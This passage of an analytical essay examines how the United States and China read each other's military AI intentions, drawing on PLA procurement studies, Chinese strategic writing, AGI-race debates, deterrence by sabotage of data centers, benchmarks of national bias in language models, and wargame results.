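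Some American analysts think the intelligence agencies are too relaxed. The National Interest's *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong* (2026) claims that the agencies understate cyber risks and China's strategy towards Taiwan, and that adversaries are counting on Americans to keep underestimating them.

The agencies come close to describing a security dilemma in AI. They write that America's lead in AI is driving other powers to build competitive industries of their own, but they don't say whether the motive is fear, ambition or profit. They are more explicit about satellites, expecting that making American ones safer "will pose a security dilemma to U.S. competitors" and will probably push them towards new weapons. They also think Chinese officials probably fear that the planned American missile shield, Golden Dome, would make Washington more willing to attack in a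 crisis.

Others tend to drop these qualifications when they repeat the assessment. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, which argues for faster American adoption, puts China's aim for 2030 in the same sentence as a warning that AI has already influenced targeting in recent wars. In the assessment, the remark about recent wars does not mention China. The agencies themselves wrote in 2025 that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power, according to Dawn's *China poses top military, cyber threat to US*. A year later they stated the aim without the "almost certainly".

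### What can requests for bids show?

The PLA publishes many of its requests to suppliers, which are closer to its plans than speeches are. Emelia Probasco, Sam Bresnick and Cole McFaul of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined thousands of requests from January 2023 to December 2024. They looked for AI in command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence, surveillance and targeting. *Learning about China's Military AI Wish List*, a blog post by the security company Rescana, puts the number at more than 9,000 and reports that most had fairly small budgets and deadlines of up to half a year, and that the PLA was trying to reach companies outside the traditional defence industry.

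CSET's *Summary of “China's Military AI Wish List”* reports that the PLA wants AI in every domain of war. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* lists examples from a Foreign Affairs article by the same three researchers. The examples include unmanned combat vehicles, ship tracking, cyber defence, tools for making deepfakes, and systems for finding targets on land, at sea and in space.

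A procurement request shows only that an office wanted something. The office may never have bought it, the product may not have worked, and the most sensitive programmes would not appear in open notices. An official who needs a new database may also call it AI to get funding. Notices can also be hard for others to check. In its own review of notices and patents, Reuters found demand for Huawei's chips among PLA affiliates, but it could not verify all the tenders that researchers at the Jamestown Foundation had seen.

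Even a perfect record of these purchases would show more about China's priorities than its aims. China would need to track ships if it wanted to invade Taiwan and keep the US Navy away, but also if it feared an American attack on its coast. Its wide interest in military AI therefore does little to show whether it seeks security or expansion. A Chinese researcher who collected American contract notices, or read Hegseth's list of seven projects, would find equally wide interest.

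The small budgets and short deadlines of the PLA's purchases suggest that it is trying many things to see what works. Although Chinese journals publish grand theory, these purchases look much like the experiments that Hegseth wants from American units. CSET cites China's fast prototyping in its recommendations as another reason for the United States to reform its own purchasing. Reform would be a sensible response to a capable rival whatever its aims, but such responses are also how two countries that fear each other push each other to move faster.

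CSET researchers found evidence that the PLA was seeking advanced American-designed chips and using language models that companies had trained on American chips, and concluded that looser export controls would help it. This argument does not depend on Chinese aims either. CSET's post *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026) drew on the same documents. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reached a similar conclusion in November. According to Arab48's *تقرير أميركي* (2026), the commission reported that the PLA wants Nvidia's chips for weapons, command systems and logistics because Chinese alternatives from Huawei and Cambricon are still less advanced.

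A government may reasonably refuse to supply a rival's army without knowing what the army will do, but the refusal also affects how the rival reads that government's intentions. The Department of War reports that Beijing condemned American export controls in 2024 as an attempt to suppress China's economic and technological development.

### Cheap models and suspected motives

American suspicions now extend to civilian software. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies that use Chinese AI. Most of the models are open-weight, so anyone can download and modify them. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the chairmen want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.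 They argue that Beijing uses subsidies, low prices and wide distribution to make other countries dependent on it.

There is good evidence that Americans use these models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to different models. In August 2026, 60 percent of American traffic on it went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models could cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, told the committees that they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility.

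There is less evidence of motive. Uren calls the account of specific security risks "a bit handwavy", because the investigators warned that ordinary tests might miss the danger but did not show that it existed. A company with a good, cheap product will gain customers whether or not its government wants to make them dependent. The suspicion does have some basis, because the American intelligence agencies expect China to keep cultivating American dependence on its critical minerals, drones and pharmaceutical ingredients, and China could see AI in the same way. To distinguish the two explanations, an analyst could look for models that Chinese companies sold abroad at a loss because officials told them to, since a competitive market would also produce low prices.

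### How China saw the Third Offset and AlphaGo

In 1988 the Chinese author Qian Xiaojiang described American work on AI software to help commanders make decisions, and suggested that China should "have some sense of urgency" and start studying it. Few people in the Chinese defence community took up the subject until 2015.

For his 2025 paper in *International Affairs*, *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, Jinghan Zeng of Lancaster University searched China's largest academic database for articles with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title. He found 140 from 1988 to 2022, totalling more than 800,000 Chinese characters. Most authors were officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics, usually at military institutes, universities or companies. Zeng reviewed every article and used software to count how often particular words appeared.

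Chinese interest in military AI rose quickly in 2015 and 2016, after Chuck Hagel, then the American defence secretary, announced the Third Offset Strategy in late 2014. Chinese strategists saw it as a plan to use AI to strengthen American forces. Some thought its purpose was to improve conventional deterrence, while others thought it was to keep the American military advantage over China and Russia. Wang Li, who worked for a large Chinese electronics company, wrote in 2017 that the United States was trying to widen the gap with potential opponents, and that "being backward means being under the control of others". Many Chinese readers would connect that sentence with the nineteenth century, when better-armed foreign powers repeatedly defeated the Qing dynasty.

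Then in March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the ancient Chinese board game Go. Chinese officers immediately saw a military purpose for the program, though it was not designed for one. The most cited and most downloaded of the 140 articles explains how AlphaGo works and what it could mean for command in war. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University, who co-wrote it, explained elsewhere why AI worried him more than earlier technologies. He argued that an army that is late to mechanize can buy newer equipment, and that a country can still build up its networks and data, though this takes longer. With AI, he wrote, "once we can't catch up, we may never catch up", because a war might not leave enough time.

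In 2016, the White House published a report on the future of AI and a research plan. Many Chinese strategists took these as signs that Washington was making AI a national strategy. China published its national AI plan in July 2017, and Western analysts noticed that it strongly resembled the American documents in both its main objectives and its individual recommendations.

Zeng found that 90 of the 140 articles mention the United States, which is named more often than all other countries combined. The articles treat it as both a rival and a teacher, copying its terms and recommending its methods. Some place China behind not only the United States but also Israel and Russia in the practical use of military AI. Meanwhile, Americans were reading headlines in which the Pentagon's former software chief said China had already won.

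A few Chinese authors were sceptical about AI. Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned in 2022 that reforms based on a vague understanding of AI and "maximized imagination" could damage the army's modernization and bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". But nearly all the other articles called for urgent action.

The method partly explains this enthusiasm. Someone who puts "intelligent" and "military" in a title probably believes in military AI already, and Zeng's search would miss a sceptical passage about AI in an article about tanks. Several of the articles survey foreign armed forces, so they would naturally mention the United States often. The timing of the surge is also weaker evidence of American influence than it first seems, because researchers everywhere became more interested in AI around 2015 as the technology improved. Zeng's stronger evidence is that the articles cite the Third Offset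 and AlphaGo as reasons to move quickly.

Zeng used only open publications, and he acknowledges that they do not give the PLA's official position. Officers who want money for a programme also have reason to exaggerate how far behind China is.

CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* found a more confident tone in 59 Chinese articles from 2020 to 2022 by similar kinds of authors, who saw AI and other new technologies as a unique opportunity to "catch up to or surpass" the United States militarily. Zeng found more interest in catching up than in overtaking. The findings may differ because the studies selected different articles, and one author can easily hope to catch up this decade and overtake later. Neither collection goes beyond 2022, so they cannot show how confident Chinese officers became after DeepSeek and other companies began to produce competitive models.

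*ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) describes how ChatGPT's success again made Chinese observers afraid of falling behind, and also made them worry about ideology and the regime's security. The government responded with rules for generative AI that aimed to preserve stability at home.

### How Chinese writers explain American motives

Wang explains the Third Offset in terms of interests. A leading power wants to stay ahead, as any country in its place presumably would. Qi Haotian, of Peking University, still writes this way. *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (Qi, 2026) says that the United States is speeding up military AI to preserve its advantages on future battlefields, while China values AI for national defence and security. The description is calm and mostly accurate, although it presents the American purpose as advantage over others and the Chinese purpose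 as only protection.

Popular commentary more often blames the American character. A column in a Chinese state newspaper, Global Times' *What is behind the rise of 'China AI threat' narrative* (March 2025), mocked American fear of China as a drama with endless sequels since the Cold War, the latest being about AI. On this view, Americans would be afraid whatever China did. Such a column is good evidence of what a state newspaper wants its readers to believe, but not of what generals think.

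Chinese military authors may hold a similar theory. According to the Department of War, PLA authors attribute American competition with China to internal contradictions in the United States, whose government, they argue, needs an external enemy to distract people from problems at home. But the Department is a party to the dispute, and its short summary doesn't show how common the theory is in Chinese military writing.

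None of the writers Zeng quotes suggests that Washington might be exaggerating its AI to make China overspend. One might expect Chinese strategists to suspect this, since some Americans credit Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative with helping to exhaust the Soviet economy. But the writers Zeng quotes are afraid of doing too little, and when Li and Du warn against wasteful reform, they blame Chinese imaginations rather than American deception.

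### Ambition abroad, necessity at home

Both countries tend to explain their own programmes by circumstances and the other's by ambition or temperament:

| | American explanation | Chinese explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Its own programme | It deters aggression and protects a lead that others threaten (Department of War, U.S. Intelligence Community) | It closes a dangerous gap with a stronger power (Zeng) |
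| The other's programme | It serves China's ambition to displace the United States (Department of War) | It serves to widen America's lead over potential opponents (Zeng) |
| The other's fears | Beijing does not examine its own conduct (Department of War) | Americans have feared China since the Cold War (Global Times) |

The last row contains the most striking resemblance. The Department of War says the Chinese theory that America needs an enemy "avoids any consideration or self-reflection by China of its own actions". The criticism is fair, but a Chinese reader could say the same of the Department's report. The Department lists American missile deployments to the Philippines and arms sales to Taiwan among Beijing's worries in 2024, but it describes the worry as a Chinese perception without considering whether the deployments gave China any reason for it.

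*The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability*, a Chinese article published by Fudan University, presents American militarization as the problem in its title and concludes that China must improve its own ability to fight with AI so that it can defend itself when necessary. It also calls for a code of conduct and more cooperation with the United States. The Pentagon likewise combines reassurance with military strength in the preface to its report, denying any wish to "strangle, dominate, or humiliate China" and promising forces so strong that nobody will even consider aggression.

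Both reassurances are easy to make whether or not they are sincere, and later statements can easily cancel them. Within weeks of that preface, Hegseth's AI strategy proposed to replace static deterrence with "dynamic pressure". A cautious Chinese analyst would probably give more weight to the strategy, which is an order to the armed forces, than to the preface.

Chinese statements about restraint are also hard to interpret. *China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, 2026) examines official, military and academic writing and finds a real debate about ethics in China. It also finds that Chinese actors use ambiguity deliberately, so that the country can cooperate internationally without limiting its options on national security. Human control is another principle in the debate, but it means control by the Communist Party. When Chinese diplomats support "human control",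 Americans may think they mean that an officer can reject a machine's suggestion, while the diplomats may mean that the machine must stay under the party's authority.

The two sides reason in the same way, but one may be more wrong than the other. China claims Taiwan and threatens to take it by force, while the United States claims no Chinese territory, so American worries about Chinese aims have a basis other than stereotypes. Chinese writers are right that Washington wants to hold back Chinese AI, though they could be wrong about its reasons. The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips partly to slow China's progress in AI.

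### Is China racing towards advanced AI?

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The new programme would try to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that is at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, said China was racing towards AGI.

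The journalist Garrison Lovely argued that the commission had offered hardly any evidence of a Chinese race to AGI. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang regard China as a serious rival, but they warned in 2025 that an American crash programme would provoke China to retaliate or sabotage the programme. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviewed the wider debate and concluded that the comparison with the Cold War comes largely from officials and commentators who treat AI as a matter of national security because it has both civilian and military uses.

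Zeng thinks talk of a race can create one. American warnings that China was winning helped bring about the restrictions on chips, and American programmes gave Chinese authors their best argument for spending more. He would like Washington to be more confident in its lead, since China watches American policy closely and has often imitated it. He also expects both countries to cut corners on safety if they believe they are in a race, for instance by shortening tests of new weapons.

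People who say that China is racing often combine three claims that need different evidence. The first, that China wants to lead the world in AI, is well supported, because Chinese leaders have said so since 2017 and have spent heavily on AI. The Department of War adds that Chinese planners expect a series of technological revolutions to let China overtake other countries.

Another claim is that China has nearly caught up. After the House war game in 2026, Michael McCaul, a senior Republican, said that China "is no longer months behind us in AI development" and that it was quickly closing the gap, which implies that some gap remained. The Department of War wrote that Chinese models had narrowed the performance gap during 2024, and their popularity with American companies suggests that they are good enough for much ordinary work. However, the two House chairmen accuse some Chinese developers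 of speeding up their progress by training on the outputs of American models. If so, those developers are partly following American companies and may find it harder to overtake them.

Chips are the clearest remaining weakness in China's AI industry. The Department of War describes an industry that stockpiles chips, writes more efficient software, invests in domestic factories, and recruits foreign engineers. Companies also buy through intermediaries. Huawei, for example, used shell companies to obtain about two million chip components from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. These efforts show that Chinese companies are determined to get more computing power, but not what they want it for, because a company that wants to sell a better chatbot needs the same chips as one that wants to build AGI.

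Public evidence is still weak for the claim that mattered most to the commission in 2024, that China was making a concentrated national effort to build AGI first. The passages on AI in the Pentagon's report and the 2026 threat assessment describe drones, cyber operations, decision support, and the rapid adoption of AI across the economy, but don't mention a Chinese project to build AGI. The requests that CSET studied are for many small products with short deadlines. Chinese companies also give away some of their best models, which would be strange if the state considered the technology a decisive secret weapon.

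None of this rules out a secret project. The American documents are unclassified, and the PLA's purchasing offices would not publish requests for AGI. China could also publish good models while keeping better ones private. But a crash programme would need an enormous number of advanced chips, and China is short of them. If the government began moving chips from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot to one place, the companies' customers and rivals would probably notice, and American analysts would have better evidence than they had in 2024.

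## Does AI make a rival's intentions harder to read?

If China did gather its best chips in one place, satellite images could show the building and its power lines, but not what the chips were computing. Analysts would have to guess, probably in line with what they already believed about China. The third state has the same problem on a smaller scale, because it can count B's guns but cannot inspect the software that controls where they fire.

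### What a satellite cannot count

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. The American experts who disagreed about Soviet aims in 1976 at least knew roughly how many missiles the Soviet Union had. No comparable number exists for B's software. B can make ten thousand copies of a program in an afternoon, and if the program is poor, they may be less useful than one copy of a good one. Photographs cannot settle how good the software is, so observers who think B is secretive will assume it is hiding something better, while those who think B is backward will assume the software barely works.

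Two governments could therefore disagree about which is stronger, and Rendall and colleagues worry that the two might go to war with each expecting to win. One government might also enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already broken into its networks.

Armed forces can use the same general-purpose language models that companies use to write letters and check invoices. Training a powerful one therefore reveals much less about a country's intentions than building a thousand tanks, which have only military uses. Almost any rich country would train such a model for commercial reasons, so, as in the Bayesian example, the evidence barely changes a neighbour's starting estimate. Whether the neighbour sees the model as a product or as a reserve of military power then depends on its existing view of the government that could requisition the model.

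Software can also change after an observer has assessed it. Suppose B lets inspectors watch its targeting system, and they confirm that an officer must approve each target. A week later B installs an update that removes the approval step. The guns and trucks look the same as before. Such easy changes particularly weaken costly signals. If B scraps its mobile bridges, it needs months to replace them, and its neighbour can watch it doing so, whereas B can restore a deleted program from a backup within minutes. The neighbour has little reason to trust a concession that it cannot see and that B can undo at once, so it will fall back on B's reputation for keeping promises.

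Offensive and defensive uses are hard to tell apart too. A program that finds flaws in computer code helps a defender to repair them and an attacker to exploit them. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) count a missile shield among the "superweapons" that AI might produce, because a perfect shield would leave the other side unable to retaliate. A rival would have good reason to fear such a shield even if its builders sincerely called it defensive. Jervis (1978) argued that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell which of the two a state is preparing for. Scholars disagree about whether AI will favour attackers, but it already makes preparations for attack and defence harder to tell apart.

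### What observers can still see

Training the largest AI models leaves physical traces because it takes enormous buildings, a lot of electricity and chips that only a few companies make. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think a state probably could not hide an attempt to build superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks) because the project would be too big. Rendall and colleagues expect such projects to become easier to hide, since better algorithms will probably let people build these systems on ordinary hardware in the long run.

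A data center's size is also weak evidence of its purpose. Katzke and Futerman believe that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI because the rest of the economy would not depend on it. That is hard to reconcile with the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that several such projects are already under way, funded by some of the world's most powerful corporations. These companies sell the models they build along the way, so a data center that serves their commercial business may also be part of a superintelligence project.

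Procurement records are more useful when they show how a model is connected to a weapon. An army that buys a language model may want it for paperwork. If it also pays a contractor to link the model to its artillery radios, that explanation becomes much less likely. Such a contract shows that the model has a military use, but not that the army intends to use it aggressively.

Doctrine is easy to publish and therefore easy to fake, but the manuals soldiers train with are harder to fake. If a state's manual told gun crews to wait for an officer's approval while the state secretly planned to fight without it, the crews would learn the wrong drill.

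Exercises may be the best evidence, because armed forces have to practise what they mean to do. If B's batteries repeatedly fire two seconds after a drone spots a vehicle, no officer can be reviewing the targets, even if B's diplomats say that humans are in control. If the batteries practise alongside bridging units and fuel convoys, the neighbour learns something about where B expects to fight. Exercises can still mislead observers, as Able Archer may have done in 1983.

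Much of this evidence concerns the people and equipment around the software. A government can use it to see an attack coming in the next few months, but it will rarely show what B would do with a much better system in five years. To judge that, the government has to rely more on its general view of B, and some writers fear that such a view could start a war.

### Would a state attack to stop a rival's AI?

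Preventive action means using force now to avoid facing a stronger rival later. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, but Hendrycks and colleagues think leaders may consider similar steps if they come to believe that a rival's AI will soon put their country permanently at its mercy.

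Katzke and Futerman make this argument against people who want the United States to race for superintelligence. Those people assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. This would require it to arrive suddenly, since rivals could keep pace with gradual progress, and to defeat nuclear deterrence. Advocates of a race also assume that governments understand this advantage and put their own survival first. But if American leaders understand it, Chinese and Russian leaders presumably do too. They would see an American project as a threat to their existence and might attack data centers and chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps using cyberattacks or conventional missiles in the hope of keeping the war limited.

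On this account, an American project could avoid a serious risk of war only if rivals did not grasp its importance, if it stayed secret, or if rivals thought they could win the race themselves. Advocates have already ruled out ignorance, the project's scale makes secrecy unlikely, and if China thinks it can win the race, the United States might lose.

Hendrycks and colleagues start from the same danger but think it could keep the peace. In what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, states are deterred from making an aggressive bid for AI dominance because they expect rivals to sabotage it, by spoiling a training run or, at the extreme, bombing a data center. They modelled the idea on nuclear deterrence and wrote in 2025 that it already described the situation of the leading AI powers. But while a nuclear launch is unmistakable, states would have to judge whether a rival's data center is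 part of an "aggressive bid" for dominance or just a large business. If satellites cannot settle the question, states may decide based on suspicion.

The case for attacking depends on several premises, and only some of them concern what the rival wants:

| Premise | What it concerns | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence would bring a sudden and decisive military advantage | Technology | Progress may be gradual, and countermeasures may protect nuclear forces |
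| The rival is close to building it | Capabilities | Tests of AI systems are unreliable |
| The rival is trying to build it first | Intentions | China does not obviously talk or act this way in public, according to Rendall and colleagues |
| The rival would use it to dominate others | Intentions | The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union |
| An attack would stop the project | Capabilities | The rival may have copies of the software and chips elsewhere |
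| The rival would limit its retaliation | Intentions | It might see the attack as the start of a larger war |

Strategic culture can influence all three premises about intentions. A Chinese planner who believes that Americans cannot tolerate an equal will readily believe that they would use superintelligence to dominate China. An American planner who has read that Chinese forces like to strike by surprise and then stop may expect a short, limited attack on American data centers, and may also expect China to accept a similar attack on its own. The second expectation does not follow from the first, because a country that prefers to keep the wars it starts brief may respond differently when another country attacks first.

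The decision to race also depends on beliefs about the rival. Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma: each state would prefer that neither raced, and will race only if it thinks the other will. Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a government values the outcome at 4 if both states hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while its rival races. Racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint because it could bring war, an AI that nobody controls, or a dangerous concentration of power at home. If p is the probability that the rival will hold back, holding back is the better choice when

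4p > 3p + 2(1 − p)

A government holds back when it puts the probability p above two-thirds. One that estimates 70 percent therefore holds back, while one that estimates 60 percent races, even though both want the same thing.

Now suppose that the government wants to dominate others and values racing alone at 5. Racing is then the better choice whatever it expects its rival to do. How a government reads its rival's culture can therefore decide whether it races too. If American officials conclude from China's history that its leaders want dominance, they will expect China to race regardless and will see no point in restraint. If Chinese officials conclude the same about the United States, they will also race, and each side's racing will seem to confirm what the other believed.

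There are good reasons to doubt that a government would attack. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would at least make them slower to go to war over it. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either bombing the other over an activity that looks harmless. Others argue that spies would soon steal any breakthrough, so no advantage would last long enough to justify a war.

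Still, Rendall and colleagues don't rule out an attack. The United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and a government might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. But the uncertainty that feeds suspicion also makes an attack harder to time. A government that can't tell whether its rival is five months or five years from success would have to guess when to attack. Cautious leaders would probably wait for better evidence, although a leader already convinced of the rival's hostility might consider waiting the greater risk.

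### When the analyst is a language model

Armed forces and foreign ministries increasingly use language models to summarise reports and compare options. The KGB's computer model in the 1980s was built on the premise that the United States was hostile, and a language model may contain similar assumptions that no official chose. Researchers have begun to look for these assumptions by changing the country named in a question and checking whether the answer changes.

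For *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), experts wrote 400 scenarios, a hundred each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. In one, a state has declared a border treaty void and wants the resources in the disputed area. The model must recommend either accepting the treaty after all or quickly occupying the area with troops. The researchers inserted different pairs of countries, such as China and Russia or the United States and Mexico, and put the resulting 66,473 questions to seven models.

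Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. All seven models showed some bias by country, and they often recommended less escalation and intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. Of the three most escalatory models, Qwen2 is Chinese and the other two are American, but Qwen2 was the only Chinese model tested, so the experiment can't show whether a model's origin matters.

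These models were giving advice, not predictions, so their answers don't show that they would predict peaceful behavior from China. A model might recommend force to the United States because its training text contains many accounts of American interventions, or because it assumes that American forces would win. The researchers used each country only in scenarios it could plausibly face, so differences between the scenarios may also explain some of the gap between countries. They acknowledge that their questions have no correct answers. The seven models are now several generations old, so the results are better evidence that such biases can exist than of what a current model would recommend.

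*Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026) criticises the benchmark for using fictional scenarios and having no standard of accuracy. The paper compares four models with 722 records from the UN Security Council. In one of its five tests, a model votes on 66 failed resolutions as the representative of a permanent member. Britain's score, for example, rises by one point if the model votes for a resolution that Britain voted against, and falls by one point if the model votes against a resolution that Britain voted for. Across the tests, the models made China and Russia look more obstructive, and Britain, France and the United States more supportive, than the standard for each test implied.

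The two sets of results are compatible, since a model could recommend that China show restraint and also predict that China will be difficult. But one of the five tests is a poor measure of bias. Choi and colleagues took resolutions that had passed, told the models that a veto had blocked them, and asked who had probably cast it. The models mostly chose Russia, which the researchers treat as a distortion because nobody had vetoed those resolutions. Yet Russia has cast more vetoes than any other country, so a well-informed person who believed the premise would also have guessed Russia. The voting test is more convincing because it compares the models' answers with countries' actual votes.

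To isolate the effect of a country's name, Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical alignment*, gave models the same policy and varied only the foreign country said to support it. The models' evaluations changed clearly with the endorser, and in a scenario about security, Claude Sonnet was the most sensitive to Chinese and Russian support. An intelligence analyst can reasonably take such support into account, because Russian backing can be evidence about whom a proposal will benefit. But it would be a serious fault to let that backing change their reading of what the proposal says.

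The largest of these experiments, *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), tested whether 12 American and 12 Chinese models would help users gain power or take it from someone else. The researchers swapped the nationalities of the user and the target. The odds of a model refusing were about 16 percent lower when a foreigner wanted to take power from an American than when the nationalities were reversed. The researchers found no overall bias for or against China, although the models were more reluctant to help Chinese users take power from people in allied or neutral countries than the other way round. These biases ran in the same direction whether the developer was American or Chinese.

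The effects were small. Refusal rates for requests to help the American side against the Chinese side differed by at most 1.7 percentage points from rates for the reverse. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning, which a ministry would normally leave on, and they measured refusals to help one person gain power rather than judgments about a country's military plans. Still, the result is evidence against the assumption that a Chinese model will always side with China and an American model with America.

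*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) reports a different result from comparing how favourably 14 models treat China and France. It traces the bias to post-training, when developers teach a model how to answer after it has learned from a mass of text. The four Chinese-made models leaned towards China, more strongly in English than in French. These models may favour China in the opinions they express without favouring Chinese users when they decide whom to help. An official can't safely predict a model's bias from its origin alone.

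Language also affects the answers of current models. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on twenty statements about the war between Russia and Ukraine, which were presented in 112 languages and produced 67,200 scores. How far the models agreed with the statements varied by language, perhaps because their training text includes each side's wartime propaganda. Two governments could consult the same model about the same war in different languages and each find its own view reinforced.

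A model has tendencies that could distort its judgment of a rival even when no country is named. In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to act as the leader of "Country A" and say, on a scale from 0 to 100, whether it would order an invasion. He used five scenarios that resemble recent or feared wars and varied seven factors, each set high or low. He ran each of the 128 combinations per scenario 100 times, for a total of 64,000 answers. The average score was about 35.

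| Factor at its high setting | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Public support at home | Up about 26 points |
| Probability of a quick victory | Up about 23 points |
| International condemnation | Down almost 10 points |
| Military deaths, economic damage or civilian deaths | Down about 5 to 10 points each |
| A closing window of opportunity | Little or no effect in most scenarios |

Other models mostly gave the greatest weight to the same two factors, but their average willingness to invade ranged from 2 points for GPT-4o to 39 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was less willing to invade when victory was more likely.

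A staff officer who asked such a model whether B would attack might get a forecast based mainly on B's public opinion and its odds of winning. The model would take those odds from the officer's briefing, even though B's decision would depend on what its own leaders believed. Many experts made the same mistake about Russia in early 2022. GPT-4o-mini also gave little weight to closing windows of opportunity, which is a weakness because fear of losing an opportunity is the usual motive for preventive war. The more advanced models that Chupilkin tried gave these windows more weight, so newer ones may do better.

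Rendall and colleagues cite a similar concern from Kenneth Payne, who thinks an AI that assumed rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. People also assume their rivals are rational, but colleagues can ask human analysts to explain their reasoning. A model can give reasons too, but they may not be what produced its answer.

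### How players imagined China

Role-playing games are another way to explore how governments might behave in an AI race. In Intelligence Rising, teams play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn, they choose up to two policies and divide their research effort, sometimes in secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three facilitators saw in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

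They report that the Chinese team was "typically more responsible and predictable than the U.S." in reducing the gravest risks from AI. It put research effort into safety and approached American companies about it. The American team was often busy with elections, and a change of president could undo its agreements.

This is not a finding about China. The hosts ran 21 of the games in Britain, seven in the United States, six in continental Europe, one in Singapore and eight online. The players came largely from circles already interested in AI strategy and its dangers, and the account mentions no Chinese officials. Someone who worries about AI safety may well fund safety research when playing China's leader because they want governments to do so. The facilitators also noticed that American players found it hard even to switch between playing a Democratic and a Republican president, so there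 is little reason to trust their portrayal of the Chinese Politburo.

The rules also favoured this result. The American team faced an election every second turn, partly decided by dice, and had to pass extra checks to nationalise a company, while China had no elections to disrupt its plans. The designers had sensible grounds for these rules, but the rules made China steadier from the start. The same three people helped design the game, ran it and wrote up what they remembered, and only 17 of the 43 games had a completed record form.

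China's responsible conduct in the games had limits. No team of any nationality delayed its most advanced AI because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitators offered that choice in almost every game. In around a third of the more recent games, competition for computing power was the main reason China moved against Taiwan, leading to an invasion to seize its chip factories. In quite a few games, the side losing the race attacked to stop the leader, much as Katzke and Futerman predict. These attacks, too, are evidence of what the players thought a losing government would do, and the players faced no real deaths or lasting consequences.

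The players saw Chinese leaders as patient and careful, which contradicts the common American picture of a reckless competitor. Their view may owe as much to frustration with American politics as to what they knew about Beijing. In at least ten of the games, more than half of the players already worked in AI development or governance. Some of them may advise governments on how far to trust China, and this view could mislead them as easily as the opposite one.

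## What reduces the risk of misreading?

Nobody could tell the players of Intelligence Rising whether their view of Beijing was right. Intelligence analysts have much the same problem, because years may pass before anyone can check a judgment about a rival's aims. They can still organise their work to find errors sooner. Governments can also act in ways that make their own intentions clearer, though they often have reasons not to.

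### Do structured methods make analysts more accurate?

The best-known method is the analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side. For B, the explanations might be that it fears an invasion, that it wants another province, and that its defence ministry had money to spend. The analyst then checks whether each piece of evidence fits each explanation, ignores evidence that fits all of them, and keeps the explanation with the least evidence against it.

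Tests of this method have been disappointing. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis*, randomly assigned fifty intelligence analysts to use the method or not on a problem whose correct probabilities could be calculated. The analysts who used it skipped some of the steps, and the evidence that it made them less attached to their first ideas was mixed. In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami reported that analysts without the method were slightly more accurate. Whitesmith (2019) also found no significant effect on confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes.

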